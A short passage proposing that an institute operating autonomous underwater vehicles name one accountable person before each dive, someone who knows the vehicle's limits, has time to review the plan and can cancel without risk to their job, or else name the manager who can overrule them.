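An institute that operates AUVs could settle for itself who answers for a vehicle's decisions by naming one person before each dive. That person would need to know the vehicle's limits, have time to examine the plan, and be free to cancel the dive without risking their job. If a manager can overrule the cancellation, the institute should name the manager instead.
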